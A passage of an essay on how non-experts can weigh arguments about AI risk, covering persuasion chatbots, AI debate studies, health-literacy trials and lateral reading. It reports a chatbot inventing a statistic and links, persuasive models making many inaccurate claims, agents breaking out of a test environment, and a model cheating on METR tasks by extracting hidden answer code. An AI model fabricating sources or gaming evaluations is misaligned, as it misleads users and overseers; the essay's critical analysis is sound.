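The attack comes closer to meeting the conditions of a different question, about whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it seeks power. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and hacking on its own initiative is one of the behaviours that count. But it is unclear whether stopping a group of agents while keeping the model behind them would count as disabling the system. The median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% if developers did try to disable or destroy such a system, compared with 0.12% if they did not.

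Some more dramatic news would change participants' estimates even less. One question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. For the median concerned participant, the figures were 20% and about 24%, so a breakthrough would leave them slightly less worried.

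A non-expert can use the method without joining an eight-week study. She writes down her current estimate of the risk, the chance that some event will happen by a fixed date, and what her estimate would be if it did. From these she can calculate what her estimate should be if the event doesn't happen. If that figure looks absurd to her, at least one of the other three is wrong, and she can find this out before the event instead of explaining it away afterwards.

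## AI advisers that argue one side or both

A chatbot can respond to any doubt a reader types in, including objections that the writers of a guide didn't anticipate. It can also argue indefinitely for any conclusion its builders choose.

### A chatbot built to convince

In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot meant to persuade ordinary people that AI could kill everyone. Samin had been making the case in person to people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He listened for what each person was missing and then explained it in a way they would find intuitive. The chatbot automates this, using background text about why alignment is hard. Samin invites people to tell it why they think AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

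The chatbot asks users how helpful its message was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The scale apparently runs from 0 to 10, since Samin and his commenters mention scores of 0/10 and 10/10. Samin reported 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46.

We can learn very little about anyone's judgement from these ratings. The two ends of the scale measure different things, since a reply can be helpful without changing a person's mind. One user gave a zero because they were already convinced. A sceptic who found a real flaw in the chatbot's argument would probably also give a low score, so good judgement would count as a failure. The average also depends on who visits. It was noticeably higher among people who came through the project's advertisements, and it fell after Samin posted about the chatbot on the Effective Altruism Forum. Samin worried mainly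 that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't.

Asking users for their view before and after, as in the surveys of conversion rates, would be an improvement, but it would still measure only how much their beliefs changed. Samin, who built the chatbot, thinks about a third of its replies are "basically perfect", which implies that about two thirds have some fault, and a non-expert has no easy way to tell which ones.

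### Invented figures and dead links

titotal, who had audited AI 2027's timeline model, tried the chatbot and posted part of a conversation. Every link in it was dead. The chatbot had also credited a real paper with a 69% figure and a quotation, and the paper contains neither. titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot".

Samin replied that a notice at the bottom of the page warns about invented links and that users rarely ask about surveys. He denied that the chatbot makes up facts to suit its side. He pointed out that elsewhere in titotal's conversations, the chatbot had said that most surveys of machine-learning researchers find estimates much lower than a 50% chance of doom. This is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but an invented figure misleads a user just as much when nobody intended it. Links also matter because they are one of the few parts of an answer that a non-expert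 can easily check.

When titotal asked why he should trust the chatbot over the 95% of experts who disagree with it, it replied that most of them had not studied the core arguments and that he should look at the arguments himself. Field's survey gives some support to the claim about experts. Looking at the arguments oneself is generally good advice, but a user who gets them from the same chatbot is still relying on it.

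AISafety.info, whose written answers take a similar side, also has a chatbot. markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*, introduced it as an early prototype that could give inaccurate answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it produces an answer in three steps:

1. It searches a curated collection of articles and posts about AI safety for passages relevant to the question.
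2. It gives those passages to a language model with an instruction to summarise them.
3. It shows the summary with links to the sources.

Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. The chatbot still makes things up sometimes, but a user who opens the links can catch a summary that misreports its source. It is harder to tell whether the source is right, and a collection drawn from the alignment literature may not include the best replies to it.

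### Would it work for any belief?

Ian Turner, another commenter, asked Samin whether the method would also work for false beliefs, and whether someone could use it to automate persuading people that vaccines are dangerous.

In his March 2017 essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (released as a recording by SSC Podcast, 2020), Scott Alexander distinguished *symmetric weapons*, such as violence and rhetoric, which work as well for the bad guys as for the good guys (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, 2019), from *asymmetric weapons*, which are stronger in the hands of the side that is right. He thought logical debate was asymmetric, but only in ideal conditions, which "may or may not ever happen in real life" (quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*).

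Samin told Turner that the chatbot does depend on being right, because nearly all its conversations are about the actual arguments and what it says about them is valid. He added that someone could change parts of its instructions to make it argue for anything, so he has not published them and shares them only with allied organisations he thinks have high integrity.

The chatbot might use only good arguments. But if a copy with different instructions persuaded people just as well using bad ones, the original's success would be no evidence that its arguments are good. To test this, someone would have to build a second chatbot, with equal care, to argue that the danger is imaginary, and compare the two. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk, though researchers have tested AI persuaders on both sides of many political questions.

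### Why AI persuasion works

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to the AI for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Each model received one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

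Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points more than a control group, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), also reports mixed results for political messages aimed at particular people.

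The models' factual claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling a model to use more facts made it less accurate. Under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the combinations of model and method that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

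False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Noels and colleagues describe another experiment, in which AI debaters using invented statistics persuaded people more than ordinary human arguments did. That comparison can't show that the invented statistics helped, because honest AI debaters might also have been more persuasive than the humans.

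*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four newer experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

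The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

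People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants rated their partner as a whole, so some may have doubted a particular claim without calling the partner a liar. Even so, these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will notice a persuasive chatbot's errors.

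Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after they took part. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A rating collected straight after a message, like Samin's, can't measure whether an effect lasts.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Political questions have no agreed right answer, so those experiments couldn't show whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer, because fact-checkers can reject many of them with some confidence. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI made believers much less sure of a theory they had chosen themselves, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

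Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI restated the theory in a sentence, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that argued against the theory and rated it again. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers had either the original kind of conversation or one that differed in a single respect. These were the results for the versions that changed the AI's replies or how the researchers presented them:

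| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was reliably worse than the original. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI works mainly by giving people relevant evidence, and that it doesn't need to seem neutral or friendly. The experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the original effect or more, so smaller ones may exist. Still, on these results, builders of persuasive chatbots have little justification for hiding their aim. In a second experiment with 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points in the original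 version, compared with only 1.4 points in a control conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. A single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the effect.

The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the original ones, with no detectable loss of effect. This seems to conflict with the political experiments, where more claims meant more persuasion. It may be because the believers had told the AI exactly why they believed, so it could answer those reasons and leave out the rest. If so, a chatbot about alignment might work better if it asked a user for her main objection and answered it briefly, instead of sending her ten arguments at once.

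Costello and colleagues argue persuasively that conspiracy believers respond to evidence more than many psychologists had assumed. But people can respond to evidence without being able to tell good evidence from bad. The AI in these experiments always argued against the theory, and nobody received an equally detailed case for it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So the answer to Turner's question seems to be that someone probably could automate persuasion about vaccines, at least to some extent, though nobody has shown that it would work as well as the truth.

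### Two advisers instead of one

If people cannot tell when an AI adviser is wrong, a second adviser whose job is to point out the first one's errors might help. AI researchers proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent. Debate is meant to turn an AI's skill at arguing into what Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for the side that is right.

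Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested the idea on 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers and labelled it true or false. The 68 judges were lay people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. A debate went as follows:

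1. The judge read a claim, decided whether it was true or false, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both had reference sources to cite.
3. The judge asked either debater a question or pointed out a problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 continued for three rounds.
5. The judge gave a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

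In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer that was correct about half the time. It presented its case, answered the judge's questions and gave its final evidence. Judges again recorded their verdicts before and after each session. They completed 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after, but the average conceals a lot of movement in both directions:

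| Judge's first verdict | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

In the third row, the judges started with the right answer and then heard one adviser argue against it. Only 49.3% kept their answer, so the AI persuaded about half of them to abandon it in a few minutes. The same persuasiveness helped in the second row, where three quarters of the judges who started out wrong accepted a correction.

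With the rows combined, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still sided with a wrong consultant most of the time.

Debate also removes one of the misleading signs that worried Goldman, who thought a novice might mistake smooth replies for knowledge. Two copies of the same model, given instructions that differ only in which side to argue, should be about equally fluent, so a judge has less reason to be impressed by style. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the arguments, and by that classification the debaters also relied on conflicting evidence more often than the consultants did.

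Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancy sessions and 8.8 debates, which suggests that only about 51 of the 68 judges contributed debates to the final data. If the other 17 were less careful or less interested, their absence may explain part of the difference between debate and consultancy. But accuracy before the sessions was similar, so it probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Confidence, and the judges with sceptical views

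The judges were also better calibrated after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. The consultancy judges would have done better by saying "50%" every time. Their wrong answers explain only part of their poor score, because they were right 60% of the time and could have scored 0.24 by always saying "60%". The debate judges were right 70.1% of the time and came close to the 0.21 they could have scored in the same way. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

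The scores should be read with some caution because many ratings were below 50. On a true-or-false question, someone who thinks her answer has only a 20% chance of being right should switch answers. Some judges evidently used the number to express how certain they felt, rather than the probability that they were right.

The benefit of debate over consultancy was much clearer for one group of judges than for the other:

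| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Advantage of debate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Sceptical judges gained seven points from debate, as mainstream judges did, although the paper's abstract describes the 4.7 points as the amount by which debate helped sceptics. Sceptics also gained five points from consultancy, and the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore gives no firm evidence that a sceptic needs the second adviser. It also does not show that sceptics and mainstream judges differ, since a direct test of that difference was inconclusive.

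Oddly, a single adviser that was wrong about half the time made sceptics more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges may have trusted the AI more, or the pattern may be due to chance. In either case, their general agreement with the scientific consensus did not protect them from a persuasive argument against a particular true claim.

### When a second adviser adds nothing

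An earlier experiment produced a much larger effect. In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, as the idea of debate predicts. But the right answer was in the text, so a debater who was right could point to definite evidence there.

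*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods on harder subjects: surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed questions with an older model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only talked to the model got 69% right. Those who also saw one argument for each possible answer got 73%, no better than if they had accepted all the model's answers. These debates had only one turn, so neither side could attack the other's case, which may be why they helped so little.

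Their main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 designed to help them check its answer.

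The guidance did not help. People who had it got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time. Twenty minutes of research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They ended up less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so the research had some value. But many said they thought the AI was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it, and people who don't know what a contradiction would look like can search for a long time without finding one.

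Poor guidance was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A reader who asks a chatbot how to check its claims may get the same mix of useful and useless advice.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential study in which people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for longer were right less often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI said. This is a sensible way to pass a test and close to what Hardwig would recommend. But it gives people no practice in noticing an AI's mistakes, and it becomes riskier as the questions get harder.

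In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues compared debate with an adviser whose position they had assigned, so judges who trusted it completely would have been right only about half the time. A real chatbot usually gives the answer that its training makes most likely, and on factual questions that answer is usually right. A more realistic comparison is therefore with an adviser that chooses its own answer, which researchers call *open consultancy*. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which debate or any similar method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Debate may protect people well from an adviser with an agenda but add little when the adviser is honest and well informed.

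The relevant comparison depends on the chatbot. A general assistant asked a factual question about AI is closer to open consultancy. Samin's chatbot is more like a consultant with an assigned position, although he assigned it a position he believes is correct, and the consultants in the experiment weren't given theirs on that basis. A non-expert who doubts the chatbot's conclusion might benefit from hearing an opponent argue the other side. Someone who wants to know what a survey of AI researchers found may only need a chatbot that searches reliably and quotes accurately.

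### Claims with sources and arguments without them

The COVID-19 claims had three features that made debate easier to test and probably made it easier to win by arguing for the truth. Experts had established which claims were true, the debaters had relevant sources, and each claim was narrow enough for a single study to settle it. If one debater said that cloth masks worked better than surgical ones, the other could cite a measurement.

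The central steps of the alignment argument have none of these features. Suppose two AI advisers debate whether people could switch off a dangerous system in time. One says that investigators found out what had happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The other says that by then the agents had already broken out of their test environment and into another company. Both statements are true, so checking the citations would not tell a judge what a more capable system would do. The better debater might win with a more vivid comparison, and nobody could check afterwards whether the verdict was right.

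Debate could still help with parts of the argument. An opponent with access to the paper that Samin's chatbot misquoted could have pointed out that it contains no 69% figure. An opponent could also point out when an adviser gives an outdated forecast or treats a survey of a few people as the view of the whole field. These corrections would remove some bad reasons for believing that AI is or isn't dangerous, though they would not settle how dangerous it is.

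AI advisers are also harder to trust on this subject, because a person who asks an AI whether AI can be trusted is consulting an interested party, or at least the product of one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. Two copies of one company's model might argue against each other and still overlook the same problems with that company's methods. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk but not remove it, because they learn from much of the same text.

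The advisers in the debate experiments were also much weaker than current ones. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Recchia and colleagues used even older models. Better advisers might find more of each other's mistakes, or they might defend false claims so well that a lay judge can no longer follow the dispute. Khan and colleagues' results support the first possibility, at least when both debaters can read a text that contains the answer.

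Researchers could test these advisers by planting mistakes in arguments about alignment. They might give every participant the same case for worrying about alignment, with an invented statistic in some copies and a faulty inference in others. One group would discuss the case with a chatbot built to defend it, another with an ordinary assistant told to be accurate, and a third with two opposed advisers. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the planted mistake and how many wrongly objected to a sound step. They would repeat the experiment with a case for reassurance.

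The invented statistic resembles the COVID-19 claims, because one adviser can look it up and show that it is false. The faulty inference, such as "This system passed every test, so it will behave safely after release," is closer to what makes alignment difficult. The opposing adviser would have no source to quote and would have to explain that a system might recognise the tests. If a second adviser helped people spot the invented statistic but not the faulty inference, debate would mainly help non-experts check facts.

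## Teaching people to check claims: evidence from health education

A chatbot helps with one argument, and only during the conversation. Schools could instead teach people a few questions to ask about any claim. Informed Health Choices, a research network, does this for claims about treatments, which it defines as anything people do to stay well or get better. The network has tested its lessons in large randomised trials and tested the learners again a year later. No tool for judging arguments about AI risk seems to have been tested as thoroughly.

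### Nine ideas in ten lessons

The network has a list of 49 key concepts, which are principles for deciding whether to believe a claim about a treatment and what to do about it. That is far too many for one school term. For secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, the researchers chose nine together with teachers, curriculum developers and students. Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, list them, in slightly different words:

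- Treatments can do harm as well as good.
- Large, dramatic effects are rare.
- Personal experience alone is a poor basis for most claims.
- A new or technologically impressive treatment may be no better than the alternatives.
- A treatment that many people use, or have used for decades, may still be useless or unsafe.
- Finding out what a treatment does requires a comparison.
- The groups being compared should be as similar as possible.
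- Small studies may mislead.
- People should weigh the benefits and savings of acting against the harms and costs.

One teacher from each school attended a two- or three-day workshop and then taught ten lessons, each meant to last 40 minutes. The teachers read the lesson plans on a phone or computer and taught with a projector or just a blackboard. Each lesson included some discussion and questions about the previous lesson, and two were reviews with a quiz. An earlier course for Ugandan primary schools used a comic book about two children, John and Julie, who learn to question what people tell them about treatments. Pupils read the story aloud, discussed it, did an activity and worked through exercises.

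The secondary-school test has 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept. In an invented example, a shopkeeper says that a new cream heals burns, because his sister used it and her burn was gone within a week. The question is how sure you can be that the cream works. The right answer is "not very sure, because the burn might have healed anyway". That answer is right whether or not the cream works, so students score for applying the concept rather than for their conclusion about the cream. Most studies of arguments about AI risk have measured only the conclusions people reach.

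The pass mark is 9 out of 18. The researchers set it with two standard methods in which judges estimate how a barely competent student would do on each question. Someone who guessed every answer would have an 11% chance of passing.

### Results after a term and after a year

*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the three secondary-school trials, which covered 244 schools and 11,344 students aged about 15 or 16. Half the schools were chosen at random to receive the lessons. The table also includes the primary-school course and a podcast for parents, both tested only in Uganda.

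| Course | Teaching time | Passed just after: taught, control | Passed a year later: taught, control | Gap in points, just after and a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary schools, three countries | about 7 hours | 58.1%, 25.7% | 52.6%, 28.7% | 32.4, 23.9 |
| Ugandan primary schools | about 12 hours | 69.0%, 26.8% | 80.1%, 51.5% | 42.2, 28.6 |
| Podcast for Ugandan parents | about 1.5 hours | 70.5%, 37.7% | 47.2%, 39.5% | 32.8, 7.7 |

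After adjusting for differences between schools, the researchers estimated that the pass rate was 33.3 percentage points higher for students who took the secondary course just after the lessons, and 25.6 points higher a year later. They had decided beforehand that a gap of less than 20 points would not matter much. After a year, the pass rate was about 1.8 times as high for taught students, and their odds of passing (the ratio of passes to failures) were 3.6 times as high, based on the pooled odds ratio.

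Chesire and colleagues report that students retained 88% of what they had learned. They calculate this by subtracting the 11% who would pass by guessing from both of the taught group's pass rates, then dividing the later result by the earlier one. But the control students did slightly better the second time, so the course's advantage shrank more than this suggests, to 77% of its initial size by the adjusted figures.

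The effect was largest in Rwanda, where 50.5% of taught students passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of controls, according to Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In Kenya the figures were 53.2% and 32.2%, and the pooled totals imply that Uganda's were close to Kenya's. Taught students therefore did about equally well in all three countries, and the effect was larger in Rwanda mainly because fewer of its control students passed.

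About 27% of students missed the second test, many probably because they had changed schools or dropped out. The losses were similar in the two groups, and when the researchers assumed the least favourable pattern of missing scores, the gap in average marks fell only from 12.3 points to 11.1. Two outside reviewers still lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to moderate.

The pass rates also look less impressive given how few students scored highly. After a year, only 15.5% of taught students got 14 or more questions right, compared with 2.4% of control students. Nearly half of the taught students failed, even though they needed only half marks to pass.

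Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, followed children aged 10 to 12 in 120 schools. The taught children did better after a year than at the end of term, but surprisingly, the control children improved even more, and their pass rate nearly doubled without any lessons. They may have learned from taking the test the first time, but the researchers considered this and four other explanations and found none of them likely.

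Many more children were missing from this follow-up. 62% of the taught children took the second test, compared with 45% of the controls. Under the least favourable assumption about the missing children, the gap in average marks falls from 16.7 points to 6.4. The published estimate of the gap in pass rates is 39.5 points, compared with 28.6 in the table. The difference probably comes from how the study converts an odds ratio into percentages, so the table's figure is safer to use.

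### Why the parents forgot

The podcast had eight main episodes, each with a short story about a treatment claim and an explanation of one concept. Research assistants visited 675 parents every week and played them either two episodes or ordinary public-health announcements. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, found that the podcast initially worked about as well as the secondary-school lessons and took much less time. A year later, the podcast group's adjusted advantage in pass rate had fallen from 34.0 percentage points to 9.8.

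Semakula and colleagues suggest several reasons. The parents listened alone, and nobody asked them to practise. Some had strong beliefs about treatments and kept them even when the podcast contradicted them. Adults may also find it harder than children do to learn new habits of thought.

The results for secondary-school teachers give some reason to doubt that age was the main problem. The teachers were adults too, and without training about a third of them failed the students' test. After the workshop and a term of teaching the lessons, 97% passed, and 94% of those who took the test again a year later still did. They were better educated than most of the parents, but they had also spent a term explaining the ideas. Practice therefore looks like the more important difference, though no trial has separated it from age. An explainer or video about AI risk is much more like the podcast than a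 term of teaching, so someone who seems to understand it at first may have lost most of the benefit a year later.

### From the test to real decisions

The researchers who designed the lessons also designed the tests that produced all these results. Semakula and colleagues point out that tests closely matched to the teaching tend to show larger effects than independent ones. Also, a student who can recognise a weak reason on a test may still not look for one at the pharmacy.

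The secondary-school researchers tried to check this a year after the lessons. They asked ten randomly chosen students in each school to recall a health claim from the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Among students who got the earlier steps right, 61.6% of the taught group judged reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of controls. But many students got an earlier step wrong, and of everyone who answered, about 23% of the taught group and 12% of controls got every step right. The lessons may have nearly doubled the share of students who could check a real claim, while leaving more than three quarters unable to.

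The evidence of an effect on students' decisions was even weaker. When explaining why they would or wouldn't follow the advice, 42% of the taught students and 34% of the controls mentioned the reliability of the claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal experience was still a very common reason in both groups, although one of the nine concepts is that people shouldn't rely on it.

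The trials also don't show whether students learned to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones or just became more doubtful. Most of the key concepts are warnings. In the primary-school follow-up, children described the last treatment claim they had heard and said how sure they were of it. If the claim rested on someone's experience or an expert's word, the researchers counted only doubt as consistent with that basis. If it rested on a study comparing treatments, they accepted either confidence or doubt, so a child who distrusted every claim would do well on this measure.

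Other results suggest that the children learned more than distrust. Those who took the course were more willing to join a study comparing two treatments (69% compared with 62%), which would be unlikely if they had simply become cynical about medicine. Among the secondary students, one of the largest gains was in judging whether the groups in a comparison were similar, and blanket suspicion does little to help with that. The parents, however, became less willing than the controls to take part in research. A better test would include more well-supported claims and penalise students who rejected them.

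The lessons also had some unwanted effects. Half of the secondary-school teachers had seen students rely on unreliable claims that the lessons had used as bad examples. A course on AI that quoted bad arguments to criticise them might have the same problem. Taught students were also more likely than controls to say they found it easy to judge whether a trial was trustworthy, even though many of them had failed the test. The researchers did not ask how sure students were of each answer, so the trials did not measure calibration.

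Readers who know no medicine can apply the same habits to the trials themselves, and with patience and a calculator they can find a mistake in one analysis. Chesire and colleagues say that students kept only about half of what they had learned about large, dramatic effects being rare, far less than for the other eight concepts. Their calculation uses 21.3% as the share of students who answered both questions correctly after a year. But the count in the same table is 1,270 out of 4,324, which is 29.4%, and 29.4% is also the figure in the text. With that figure, retention is about 89%, much the same as for the other concepts.

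### Checking the source instead

Another kind of training teaches people to ask who is making a claim before they look at the claim itself. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at a page, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time.

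Students can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In a study of American high schools that Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues published in 2022, teachers gave six 50-minute lessons in it. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in comparison classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the health trials. It also does not show whether the students still left unfamiliar websites to check them a year later.

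The tests used for the two kinds of training measure different skills. In the health tests, students read a claim and its basis, then identify what is wrong with the basis. In lateral-reading tests, they look at real websites and explain in their own words whether to trust them, which is closer to what people do at home. But a student could get a perfect score on a lateral-reading test and never notice that a reputable organisation had drawn a big conclusion from a small study. A student with a perfect score on the health test might carefully analyse a study without realising that a company had invented it.

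Jonathan Osborne and Daniel Pimentel argued in *Science, misinformation, and the role of education* (2022) that schools should concentrate on teaching students to evaluate sources. Judging evidence in a technical field takes years of learning, and even scientists are outsiders in every field but their own. Schools can't make students experts on vaccines, climate and nutrition, but they can teach them to ask whether a source has a conflict of interest, whether it has the relevant expertise and whether the experts in that field agree. This argument is close to Hardwig's case for deferring to experts, applied to schools.

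The health trials partly counter this argument. They show that many teenagers, and even ten-year-olds, can learn to ask whether there was a comparison, whether it was fair and whether it was large enough. Students can ask these questions without redoing the science, and the answers often expose the worst claims. But the trials also partly support Osborne and Pimentel, because about half the students still failed and those who passed had learned only the simplest checks.

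The two approaches conflict most directly over experts. The podcast and the primary-school course both taught that an expert's opinion alone is not a reliable basis for a claim about a treatment. A year after the primary course, 68% of the taught children answered both questions on this correctly, compared with 43% of the controls. The principle is partly right, since doctors often disagree and do not always base their views on good studies. But suppose a nurse tells a child with malaria to take a particular drug. The nurse's advice may rest on dozens of trials the child has never heard of, and doubting it just because she mentions none of them would be dangerous. Osborne and Pimentel's question about whether other experts agree works better here.

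It works much worse for the alignment argument, where there is no consensus. Their other two questions remain useful, but a reader can answer both and still face two qualified experts who disagree, as Goldman's novice does.

### An AI claim with three answers

Nobody has run a trial to see whether health lessons help people judge claims about AI. Some students said they had used the ideas outside health, but the only evidence for this is their own account. The following example therefore illustrates how the questions might apply to AI, but it isn't evidence that people who have taken the course would ask them.

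In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and gave three very different estimates of its 50% time horizon. This is the measure behind the simpler of *AI 2027*'s forecasting methods, but with a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and calculates it as follows:

1. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
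2. It has the AI system try each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. It finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a system with a horizon of 11 hours would succeed at a third of 22-hour tasks.

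GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
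| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The same behaviour gives a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those four tasks out and 70% if cheating counts as success.

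### Questions a non-expert can ask

Someone who reads on social media that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 270-hour tasks could start with lateral reading. A search might lead her to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and from there to the post where METR says that none of its three figures is a robust measurement. That is enough to reject the claim. The questions from health education help her understand why METR says this and what she can still conclude.

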